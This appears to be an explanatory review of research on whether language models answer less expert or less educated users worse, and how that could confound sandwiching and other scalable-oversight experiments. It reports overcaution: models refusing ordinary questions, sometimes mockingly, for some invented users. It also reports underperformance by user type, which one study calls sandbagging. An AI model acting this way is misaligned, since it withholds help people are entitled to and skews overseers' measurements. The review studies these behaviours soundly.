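# Model behavior toward weak overseers as a confound in sandwiching and non-expert oversight experiments

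## What is a sandwiching experiment, and what is the suspected confound?

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI model on tasks where the model knows more or can do more than its supervisor. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely heavily on human judgement in training. People rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers like the ones they rated highly. When the raters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, training rewards whatever looks right to them. Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as having two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge, and want to test them before models surpass every human expert.

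Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed such a test in 2021 and called it sandwiching. Her main example was medical advice. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on outdated and debunked research and a great deal of what lay people write about illness on social media. When given a health question, it tended to respond as a random internet user would. It could plausibly give better advice, and Cotra wanted to know whether people with no medical training could get it to do so.

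*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment on her plan. It sets a strict challenge in which a group of non-clinicians must get the model to give only appropriate advice, without ever consulting a clinician or the medical literature. For example, they might ask the model each question in many different ways and keep only the answers that are the same every time and come with sensible reasons. That could fail, and the non-clinicians would have no sure way of noticing, so doctors need to mark the results at the end.

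### The roles and the rules

Sandwiching is named for the model's position between two groups of people. Below it are non-expert participants, who understand the task and make an honest effort but do not know enough to do it or check the model's work without help. Above it are experts, who have that knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably apply it when asked a plain question.

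The participants may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. They work with the model until they believe they have made it reliable, and only then do the experts judge whether they were right. The researchers use that verdict to revise the method and start again. The analogy depends on the ban on expert help, because the participants stand in for people who will one day face a model that no living expert can check. The researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, with no expert to judge the result.

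Not every task suits the design. A workable project needs:

- a measure of success that does not depend on the participants, either expert judgement or an answer key;
- a model that can outperform the participants;
- room for improvement over ordinary methods, which should fall short mainly because the model fails to apply what it knows (if it simply lacks the knowledge, no oversight method will help);
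- some method with a reasonable chance of doing better.

The participants' weakness can be real, as when people without legal training answer law questions. Researchers can also create it, for instance by allowing five minutes for a story that takes at least fifteen to read.

Cotra's example may soon stop meeting these conditions. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported on a JAMA essay arguing that AI working alone may soon outperform physicians, including those who use AI, in at least some parts of health care. If that happens, doctors can no longer serve as the top layer, and researchers would have to check the answers against something else, such as patient outcomes.

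### What the researchers compare

Sandwiching experiments usually compare three conditions: participants alone, the model alone, and participants with the model's help (the assisted condition). If assisted participants score higher than both the model and the unaided participants, the method has achieved something that neither could separately. If they score higher than unaided participants but only match the model, they could have done as well by copying its answers. If they score below the model, correct answers were lost in the assisted condition.

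That last outcome is common when people work with AI. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, describes a meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments in which pairing improved results where the humans were better than the model and made them worse where the model was better. Sandwiching experiments deliberately use tasks where the model is better, so a disappointing team score should be expected, though it is harder to explain.

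### The confound

A confound is a factor that varies along with the thing under study, so researchers cannot tell which of the two produced the result. Sandwiching experiments study an oversight method, and the suspected confound is that the model gives participants worse answers than it would give experts who made the same request, because the participants seem to be non-experts. The team's score would then depend on how the model treats non-experts as well as on the method.

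Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, give an example of what this could look like, using a case of frontotemporal dementia. The clinician's version of the case includes the words "no hallucinations". In a version written in the patient's voice, the same denial reads "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the clinician's version, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a frontotemporal dementia. Given the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is marked by visual hallucinations.

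If that exchange took place in a sandwiching experiment, the lay participant would report the facts faithfully, receive the wrong diagnosis, and submit it, lacking the medical knowledge to object. The experts would mark it wrong. The same model would probably have given the right diagnosis to a neurologist who typed the clinical version, but the low score would count against the oversight method.

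However, the models in this case seem to have misread a figure of speech, which is different from taking the speaker for a lay person and answering accordingly. Singh and colleagues also do not claim that wording alone caused the result. The retellings in a patient's voice were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, most added some clinically relevant detail, and the researchers generated them with different settings.

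*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) isolated the effect of who is asking more cleanly, by placing a short biography of an invented user before each multiple-choice question and leaving the question unchanged. In some cases Anthropic's Claude Opus declined to answer a user with little schooling, saying the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", but gave other users the correct answer. The question was worded the same way for every user, so its wording can't explain the difference.

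Whether this behavior is a confound depends on what researchers conclude from the experiment. Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned when it is able to do a task but performs poorly when simply asked. A model that withholds from a villager what it tells a professor fits that description, and a good oversight method should overcome the problem. The behavior is therefore not a confound if researchers only want to know whether these participants got reliable answers from this model. It becomes one when they draw a conclusion about the method itself, for example that people cannot judge a model's arguments or that one format works better than another, because a model with the same knowledge but without this behavior could give a different result with the same people and method.

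The word "suspected" is there for a reason. No published sandwiching experiment is known to have measured the effect directly.

### Three causes of a low team score

A team may score low because the model treated it poorly, but there are other possible explanations, and at least one is probably more obvious.

**The participant left out something the model needed.** Non-experts often do not know which details matter. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the main referent from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on about a third of the stripped questions. They guessed at the rest, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52%. The wording of the answers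 gave little warning of these errors. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to stripped questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be chance. All of this could happen without the model forming any impression of the asker, so an expert who left out the same detail would presumably get the same guess.

**The participant misused a good answer.** In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers rated the accuracy of a statement, read a model's response to it, and then rated the statement again. Although participants had read the corrections, most forms of correction did not reliably get across that a false statement was false. Participants' habits can also raise a human-model team's score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) revisits the exam questions from the first sandwiching experiment and finds that assisted participants were less likely to be right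 when their conversation went beyond one turn, though harder questions may lead to longer conversations. It suggests that some of the team's gains may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise taking the model's word. A team can beat both the person and the model this way without anyone weighing an argument.

**The model gave a worse answer because of who seemed to be asking.** In this case, the message contains what the model needs, and the fault is in the answer before the participant reads it. The answer may be wrong, thin, or a refusal. This is user-dependent answer quality, the only case covered here.

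Lay wording makes it hard to separate from an omission. For *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), a study of how the framing of medical questions affects models' answers, the researchers rewrote technical questions in plain language. "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" The plain version names neither the treatment nor the particular cancer. If a model answered it less precisely, that might be a fair reply to a vaguer question. (The study found no sign that plain wording changed the size of the framing effect, which is a narrower matter than whether lay people get worse answers.)

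Singh and colleagues partly ruled out omissions as the explanation. In 84 of their retellings, the original clinical text happened to appear word for word after the patient's account, so every original fact was there in clinical language. The models still scored 6.8 percentage points lower than on the clinical retellings of the same cases. The researchers also had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case and then answer from its own rewrite. Averaged over 11 models, the penalty for the patient's voice fell from 9.8 points to 4.7. So in many cases the patient had supplied enough information for a correct answer, and the model had failed to use it. These checks cannot settle whether the models were reacting to the kind of person speaking or having trouble with long and figurative text.

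In a live experiment, the causes will also affect one another. A participant who writes "womb cancer" leaves out a detail and also gives the model a hint about their own training. If the model then gives a vague answer, the participant can misread it more easily than a precise one.

### Why the model-alone score does not reveal it

The model-alone condition is unlikely to reveal whether the model gives lay people worse answers, because it measures what the model can do without a visible user. Bowman and colleagues gave their model the question, four lettered choices and the word "Answer:", and recorded the letter the model assigned the highest probability. This exam-style prompt contains no personal story or half-understood term, so it gives almost no evidence of how much the asker knows. In the assisted condition, by contrast, participants typed their own messages into a chat window, and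 the interface did not pass the question along for them.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in exam format, and also 80 when specialists ask them in their own words, but only 65 when lay people do. Lay participants working with the model score 68. They have slightly improved on the 65 correct answers they received, but researchers comparing 68 with 80 would naturally conclude that the participants discarded correct answers. To find the 65, the researchers would have to grade the model's answers in the transcripts.

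A prompt with no description of the user is also not a neutral stand-in for the average user. Sadi and colleagues put 50 medical questions to their five models, first with no introduction and then with a line presenting the asker as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers to the anonymous asker averaged 188 words, compared with 259 for the patient and 268 for both the physician and the researcher, and all five models gave the anonymous asker the shortest answers. Answer length did not differ detectably between the patient and the physician, which is weak evidence against the confound. But Sadi and colleagues measured only length, so the longer answers may have been no better, and the patient's answers may have been less accurate than the physician's despite their similar length.

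A model's score with no user described becomes informative once the model also gets the same questions from different apparent users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran every question without a biography and with each biography, so they could measure how much the model's accuracy changed when only the asker changed.

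## Do language models give worse answers to people who seem less expert?

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, described users to language models as either very educated or very uneducated and then asked questions on their behalf. The models answered less accurately for the very uneducated users. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, so a wrong answer usually meant that the model had endorsed a popular falsehood. Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging, in the sense of giving worse answers to people who seem uneducated. (Other researchers use the word for deliberate underperformance.)

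Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who studied the question two years later, point out several limitations of the 2022 test. It varied only stated education, used one set of questions and covered no publicly available model. It also reported no baseline score, so readers could not tell whether scores had fallen for the uneducated user or risen for the educated one.

Later tests confirm that models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, but less expert people don't always get the worse answer. Some models from 2024 and earlier were less accurate for users with little schooling, while others lost almost no accuracy. In a 2026 audit of six commercial models, five gave self-described experts fewer facts than they gave novices.

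### Wrong, missing, withheld or merely simpler

These studies count different things as a worse answer, and the differences matter to someone who can't check the model's work.

A wrong answer does the most damage, because a lay person is unlikely to spot it. Someone who gets a refusal knows they have nothing to submit yet, and can rephrase the question or try again. Omissions are harder to notice than refusals, since every sentence in an answer may be true even when it leaves out the one fact that would have settled the question.

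Simplifying an answer doesn't always make it worse. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to the user's level, novices need short answers that avoid jargon and explain the basic concepts, while experts expect dense answers that open with the conclusion and leave out the groundwork. If so, a good answer to an expert would contain fewer elementary facts than a good answer to a novice, and a researcher who counted facts would score it lower. But simplifying can also drop a condition that the answer depends on. If someone asks whether they can take two medicines together and the full answer is "yes, below a certain dose", a bare "yes" is easier to read but wrong for anyone above that dose.

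Accuracy scores usually don't distinguish refusals from errors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues divided correct answers by questions asked, so a refusal lowered a model's score as much as an error did.

### What a biography changes

They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model from Meta, on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset. As a control, they also asked every question without a biography. They told the models to reply with only one of the answer choices.

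The four main biographies combined two levels of schooling with two levels of English:

- Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate;
- Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect";
- Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'";
- Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little school and speaks English, "but not fancy".

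On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and the non-native speakers than for the control. The results on SciQ were weaker. Claude was less accurate for both less educated users, Llama 3 was less accurate only for Alexei (and only at p < 0.1), and GPT-4's drops were not statistically significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for Alexei, who had both little schooling and imperfect English.

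GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users on the 437 TruthfulQA questions that target models' known weaknesses, but not on the other 380. Sandwiching experiments also rely on tasks that a model could do but doesn't do reliably, so an effect limited to such questions could still matter to them.

Jimmy whittles wood and fixes old cars, and Alexei fishes and dreams of seeing big cities. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they simulate, that their own generated biographies suffer from this, and that it may exaggerate the results. The biographies also mix schooling with dialect, hobbies and nationality. To isolate schooling, the researchers made pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

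| Model and question set | No biography | American, more schooling | American, less schooling | Iranian, more schooling | Iranian, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
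| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The table shows no significant differences for GPT-4. Its earlier drops in score on TruthfulQA may therefore be due more to how Jimmy and Alexei speak than to their education.

Claude shows the suspected behavior most clearly. It scored about 2.4 percentage points lower for the less educated American user than for the better educated one on both TruthfulQA and SciQ. For the less educated Iranian user, it scored 11 points lower on TruthfulQA and more than 25 points lower on SciQ than for the better educated Iranian. These larger gaps come from one model and one kind of user, so quoting them without that qualification would be misleading.

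Llama 3's results follow no simple pattern. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by at least 11 points, and the score was lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, it scored higher with a biography than without one, and highest for the less educated Iranian. The extra text may simply have interfered with its answers on SciQ. When the researchers used biographies adapted from the web pages of real doctoral students, its SciQ score stayed at about 90%.

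The null result for GPT-4 has an exception. With another set of biographies describing less educated users from the United States, Iran and China, its SciQ score fell from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%. The drop was small but statistically significant for each biography.

#### Claude's refusals

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% in the control condition. Neither trait alone had this effect. Claude refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 refused almost nothing, and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

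Some refusals were on subjects that might plausibly trigger a safety filter, such as weapons, drugs and nuclear power, but others were on basic anatomy. One SciQ question asks what type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude correctly answered "nuclear" when the prompt included no user biography, but it declined to discuss explosives with the less educated Russian user and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead.

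The researchers also read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of its responses to highly educated ones. A mocking response could still be correct, as when Claude told Alexei in imitation broken English that he was describing a bar graph.

The published refusal rates combine both question sets and several biographies, so they do not show how much of the Iranian user's 26-point drop on SciQ, relative to no biography, came from refusals and how much from errors. This gap matters for an oversight experiment because participants would know that something had gone wrong if the model refused, but not if it gave a wrong answer.

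### An asker who does not fit the question

Few participants in an oversight experiment would introduce themselves as Alexei does. They are more likely to be educated people with no background in the subject of the questions. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Who's Asking?*.

The researchers asked six models factual questions from five question sets, preceding each question with a short description of the person asking. The correct answer was the same whoever asked. Some descriptions fitted the question, and others were drawn at random from a large public collection. For example, an aspiring shipbroker might ask where a German biologist had studied medicine.

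The mismatch reduced accuracy most on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, where all six models did significantly worse. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 40% to 18%, and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 53% to 44%. The drops were smaller for two open-weight models from 2025, Llama 4 (49% to 45%) and DeepSeek-R1 (45% to 42%). No model did significantly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and only Claude 3 Sonnet did significantly worse on ordinary trivia.

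Akpinar and colleagues then examined 2,000 cases in which a model was right with one version of the prompt and wrong with the other. One researcher and a language model sorted the answers by type of failure, and an answer could have more than one type. A claim not to know appeared in 868 answers, a remark that the question did not match the asker in 565, and a refusal on those grounds in 206. For example, when a Colombian swimmer asked which boat builder invented the hovercraft, the response was only that the question seemed unrelated to swimming. Occasionally the model responded as if the description of the asker applied to itself. Its response to an orthodontist's question about a river was that its own knowledge was "focused on dentistry". So a good part of the lost accuracy came from failures that a participant could notice.

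#### Expertise on its own

Akpinar and colleagues also tested three Claude models with askers who differed in authority but were all interested in the subject. The same question might come from a high school student with a science fair project, a graduate student or an established specialist. The models usually answered the high school student no less accurately than the specialist. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 49% of the biomedical questions correctly for the student and 45% for the specialist, but on graduate-level science it answered 33% correctly for the student and 38% for the specialist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two on any question set.

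Describing the user as a beginning reader lowered accuracy in some cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 49% of the graduate-level questions correctly for these users and 54% for advanced readers, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored about ten points lower on the biomedical questions for beginners. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant effect. But the beginners sound like children ("a young student who likes learning about famous doctors"), and adult participants in oversight experiments do not. The models were generally about as accurate for middle-level readers as for advanced ones, except for Claude 3 Sonnet on graduate-level science.

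These comparisons have a flaw that could distort them in either direction. The tested models could see the question when they wrote most of the descriptions, and some descriptions contain a hint. For a question about which university the biologist Jürgen Aschoff attended, the graduate student's description mentions German universities, while the high school student's does not. A model could answer better because of the hint, without treating the person described as more expert.

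The asker's attitude sometimes mattered more than their expertise. On SimpleQA, a set of short and often obscure factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32% with no description of the asker, 15% when the asker seemed to believe whatever they read, and 16% when the asker seemed to be a sceptic who demands proof. On trivia, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 88% with no description, 49% for the credulous asker, and 78% for the sceptic. A participant who visibly trusts the model might therefore get different answers from one who visibly doubts it, even if they know equally little.

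All these figures come from runs in which the researchers instructed the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. In a preliminary test on SimpleQA, an unrelated description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% of its original value without that instruction and by 0.3% with it. The measured effects may therefore understate what happens in ordinary chats that lack the instruction.

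#### Users who seem ill-intentioned

Traits other than inexperience can also change a model's answers. In one case that Akpinar and colleagues report, a self-described safecracker asked which European country's parliament is called the Vouli. The model replied that it could not help with illegal activities, although it had answered "Greece" when the user gave no description.

Refusals are easy to detect, but even when models don't refuse, they tend to give less detailed medical advice to users whose messages hint at wrongdoing. The answers contain fewer points, though each point is no less likely to be correct. The effect is small and inconsistent, and it mostly disappears on multiple-choice questions, where extra detail doesn't raise the score. Participants in an oversight experiment are unlikely to hint at wrongdoing, but if a model did give them less detail for some other reason, an experiment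 scored on multiple-choice accuracy could miss it.

### Newer models, and which way the effect runs

In tests of models from 2025 and 2026, answers still vary with who appears to be asking. Users who say they are novices do not consistently get worse answers, and often get more complete ones. The large accuracy losses for less educated users occurred in older models, chiefly Claude Opus.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) audited six commercial models in April and May 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They asked each model four questions about quitting smoking on behalf of twelve invented users. One was a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background, and another was a 40-year-old lung specialist who secretly smoked. They then used software to search each answer for seven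 kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, withdrawal symptoms and health risks.

Claude Sonnet mentioned an average of 4.17 of the seven facts to novices and 2.74 to experts. Claude Haiku mentioned 4.42 and 3.44, and Grok 6.30 and 5.78. The two Gemini models also mentioned more to novices, by 0.53 and 0.34. Only GPT-5.5 mentioned slightly more to experts, 4.92 against 4.72. When the lung specialist asked Claude Sonnet how to quit smoking, one answer focused on the shame health workers feel about smoking and included only two of the seven facts.

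The experts may not have been worse off. The lung specialist had told the model that he knew the clinical literature, so he had little need to be told that nicotine patches exist. Yousefi and colleagues reply that a doctor may know of a drug without ever having considered taking it. They also doubt that the two Claude models gave experts the same facts in denser prose, because these models' answers to experts and novices were similar in length. But the researchers' software matched words, so it could not check whether a statement was correct or whether a missing fact would have been useful. The invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the only cause of the gap.

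All six models used phrases such as "talk to your doctor" more often with novices than with experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of its answers to experts, and Claude Haiku did so in 61% and 9%. Yousefi and colleagues describe these as referrals in place of an answer, but the software recorded a referral whenever such a phrase appeared. Most of these models also gave novices more facts, so many of the referrals probably accompanied an answer.

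Most of the models could supply the missing facts when told to, so their original omissions did not reflect a lack of knowledge. The researchers repeated the audit with an added instruction to give every user the same core medical facts, in whatever tone suited that user. Excluding a question about pregnancy, which needs different advice, Claude Sonnet's average rose from 3.71 facts to 5.08. Grok's fell by 0.61, partly because its answers became much shorter.

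The clearest difference between age groups was in how often models named prescription drugs. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds, and the other five models also named them least often to teenagers. Part of that gap may be medically appropriate, since US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents, and leaving them out makes an answer worse only if the person needed to know about them. A model could still name a drug and explain why it is not the first choice at that age.

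#### Accuracy and wording

The smoking audit does not show whether current commercial models make more errors for people who seem uneducated. Singh and colleagues did score accuracy in 2026 and found it was lower for prompts in the patient's voice, but the difference may come from length and wording rather than from the speaker's apparent lack of expertise.

Wording alone can lower the quality of a model's response. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese speakers' real chatbot requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then collected responses from 34 open-weight models. They rated the requests on a four-point scale for several aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and spelling. Responses scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, on a five-point scale, for each one-point increase in one aspect. Responses from a model ten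 times larger scored about 0.21 points higher, so a participant who writes poorly in several respects could lose as much quality as they would by using a considerably weaker model.

Some of that loss probably reflects missing information. Content, meaning how relevant and developed the ideas in the request were, was one of the aspects with the strongest effect, and a vague request gives any model less to work with. Correct grammar did not help consistently, and among requests with similar meanings, it was associated with slightly worse responses. A language model did the scoring, and its ratings correlated only moderately with those of human readers (0.55). Zhou and colleagues studied tasks such as editing, translation and fiction, so their results provide little evidence about how often a model gets a fact wrong.

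Models can also answer two users differently without giving either a worse answer. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added the same new question to the end of each. In some subject areas, the responses of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B differed detectably between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. On medical questions, for instance, Black users were more likely to be advised to see a doctor, which could be better or worse advice depending on the symptom.

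The size of that result needs careful interpretation because, for the medical and legal topics, Kearney and colleagues chose questions on which the model was least certain, where a small influence is easiest to detect. They also measured the probability of "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer a user would see. They compared groups by traits such as ethnicity, gender and age, so the study doesn't test the effect of expertise. But it does have the advantage of giving the models only an earlier conversation rather than an invented biography.

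## Can a model tell that an experiment's participants are not experts?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers told the model who was asking. Participants in an oversight experiment may never say who they are, so the model can treat them as non-experts only if it infers their lack of expertise from something else. The relevant factor is perceived expertise, meaning how expert the model takes the user to be, which may differ from what the user knows.

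Participants' messages usually contain some evidence of how expert they are, but models don't detect it reliably, and participants can hide it by copying the wording of a written question. Researchers have found signs that small open-weight models represent the user's expertise internally, but they have not measured whether this makes answers to non-experts less accurate.

### What gives a participant away

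The most obvious cue is a participant's stated background. If a participant begins with "I'm not a doctor, but", the model doesn't have to infer that they lack medical expertise. Some models answer less accurately when given invented user biographies, which shows that they react to such statements.

Researchers can also supply the cue in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. If those instructions describe a study of people without legal training, the model has that information about every participant, even those who write like experts.

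Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, deliberately told their assistant the user's level of expertise. The assistant answered questions about a business software platform, and they instructed it to give novices detailed, step-by-step explanations with little jargon and experts short, technical ones. Even these explicit instructions worked only partly. With the original prompt, replies met the requested readability preference 53% of the time, and the best of 15 alternative prompts raised that to 76%.

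Vocabulary is the most obvious cue in what a participant writes. A non-expert might write "womb cancer" instead of "uterine carcinosarcoma". Spelling is less reliable, because an expert may also make mistakes when hurrying or writing in a second language.

Follow-up questions can reveal more about a participant's expertise than the first question. To rate users' expertise, Li and colleagues adapted a prompt that lists signs of a novice, including vague questions, mistaken assumptions, and trouble with terminology. The prompt describes experts as comparing methods and applying concepts to new problems. A participant who asks what a word in the last answer means shows a gap that their first message may have hidden. But participants also learn vocabulary during a conversation, and one who repeats the model's terms may look more expert by the fifth message than in the first.

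### When novices copy the question

Li and colleagues first looked for expertise cues in 1,198 logged messages to the assistant, 781 from intermediate users and 417 from experts. The experts wrote longer sentences (11.0 words against 9.7) and used nearly twice as much of the platform's jargon. The logs contained no messages from novices, so the researchers assumed that novices would write even shorter sentences and use even less jargon.

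They then recruited 16 users of the platform for a timed test. Three experts finished without consulting the assistant, so the analysis covered 13 people: five novices, four intermediates and four experts. Each person answered two sets of eight questions from public certification exams, one with the ordinary assistant and one with the version adapted to their level, with ten minutes per set. Participants were asked not to copy the questions into the chat.

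The novices often copied them anyway, sometimes word for word. Their messages therefore looked like the experts' messages in the logs:

| Level | Messages per person | Average length | Jargon terms | Expertise as rated by a model (0 = novice, 2 = expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 17.6 | 20.1 | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| Intermediate | 12.0 | 9.3 | 1.60 | 0.31 |
| Expert | 10.3 | 10.8 | 1.22 | 0.44 |

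Li and colleagues suggest that the novices copied the exam's wording because they did not know how to break the problems down. Copying was also the quickest option, since they had little more than a minute per question.

The result is the opposite of what the researchers had assumed about novices, which they had to assume because they had no earlier novice messages to compare. As in the logs, experts wrote longer messages than intermediates and received higher ratings. Half of the 177 messages came from five novices, so one or two who habitually copied text could have shifted the averages considerably.

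The ratings were also low for everyone, and even the experts in the logs averaged 0.53 on a scale where 1 meant intermediate. A model that rates nearly everyone as a beginner has less basis for treating actual beginners differently.

The adapted assistant based each person's level on their job and experience, so the misleading messages did not affect the level it used. Novices answered 56% of their assisted questions correctly with the adapted assistant and 49% with the ordinary one, while intermediates answered 51% correctly with the adapted assistant and 56% with the ordinary one. The groups are too small to support a conclusion. Li and colleagues warn that an assistant that inferred expertise from messages like these could give novices short, jargon-heavy answers meant for experts.

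When an experiment supplies written questions, participants can paste in the exam writer's wording, which doesn't show whether they are experts themselves. The model's first answer should therefore be much the same for a novice and a specialist who paste the same text. The answers can differ once participants paraphrase or ask follow-up questions. A rule against copying, if participants obey it, gives the model a stronger cue to their expertise because they have to use their own words. People who bring their own problem, such as a set of symptoms, have no expert wording to copy.

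Exposure to the confound depends partly on what participants type, which researchers can check in the transcripts. Li and colleagues scored the overlap between each message and the exam question out of 100. Novices averaged 74.7 and experts 67.5, so experts also stayed fairly close to the exam's wording.

### How well models infer expertise from text

A model's judgement of a person's expertise is unstable when the text is only an exam question. In August 2026, *Clarify User Expertise* reported a test in which GPT-4o judged the asker's expertise five times for each question, choosing one of five levels or "unknown". The paper reports agreement between runs as Fleiss' kappa, scaled so that 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. On difficult questions from many disciplines, agreement was 41, and GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28% of the time. On school science questions, agreement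 was 31 and the "unknown" rate was 83%. Asking the model to reason step by step before judging lowered agreement on the difficult questions to 28.

These questions had no real asker, so the test measured consistency, not accuracy. "Unknown" was arguably the right answer, since anyone can paste a technical question. The test also forced an explicit judgement that a chatbot doesn't normally have to make. But if a model's treatment of users varied as much as these labels did, the same participant might get an answer suited to an expert on one attempt and to a novice on the next. That would add noise to an experiment, but would bias the result only if non-experts got worse answers on average.

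A model can estimate users' expertise much more accurately if it asks them a question or two. *Clarify User Expertise* also describes a chatbot that practised on simulated users to learn which questions to ask to find out what users know. It asked 1.2 questions on average, and its estimates were nearly three times as accurate as those of existing methods. An assistant that asks participants clarifying questions for some other reason could also learn what they know.

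In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) studied messages from 40 real people, mostly university students, who used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. Participants rated their own expertise on a five-level scale for each query, 1,270 in all, and GPT-4.1 then estimated those ratings. It was off by an average of 0.49 levels when given only the wording, 0.79 when given only typing behavior, and 0.40 when given both. People with more expertise typed technical terms faster and more steadily. Ordinary chatbots receive only the finished message, so 0.49 is the relevant figure for them.

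Even that figure overstates what a model could infer in an oversight experiment, because GPT-4.1 saw ten earlier queries from the same person with that person's self-ratings, which showed how they usually rated themselves. In one case, it based its answer of "beginner" partly on the earlier ratings, according to its own explanation. Its estimates were worse when the examples came from other people.

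Four methods from earlier research, which used neither keystrokes nor these rated examples, missed by 1.16 to 1.35 levels. Just over half of the queries were rated novice, and with that mix of ratings, always answering "novice" would have missed by only about 0.95 levels. One of the four methods judged users from all their messages in a session and the replies, which is close to what a chatbot could do in an experiment. It missed by 1.31 levels and placed most people in the middle of the scale.

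Broad phrasing can also mislead a model. A participant who claimed expert knowledge asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know about" two methods of scheduling computer tasks. GPT-4.1 judged from the wording alone that the participant was a novice.

### Reading the user from inside a model

A model might respond to a user's apparent expertise even if it can't label that expertise consistently when asked. Some researchers therefore study the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user went to college. If the probe predicts well on new conversations, the activations contain that information in a simple form.

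In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot. They used two language models to generate thousands of conversations with simulated users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On conversations held back from training, the best probe identified the user's education correctly 96% of the time.

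Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on short sequences from the text of the same conversations, without using the model's activations. It reached 92% to 98% accuracy across the four attributes, about the same as the probes. The invented users were written to reveal the attribute, so a probe could succeed by detecting telltale words. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

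Chen and colleagues also showed the probes' output to 19 people while they chatted. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, and "college and beyond" was one of only three education categories. A probe that always gave that answer would have been right about everyone's education, so the result can't show whether the model could pick out a less educated participant.

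Later work suggests that statements about a user may affect a model differently from impressions it forms from real conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model real chatbot conversations and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, including the user's level of education. They treated the answers as the model's beliefs, whether or not the answers were correct.

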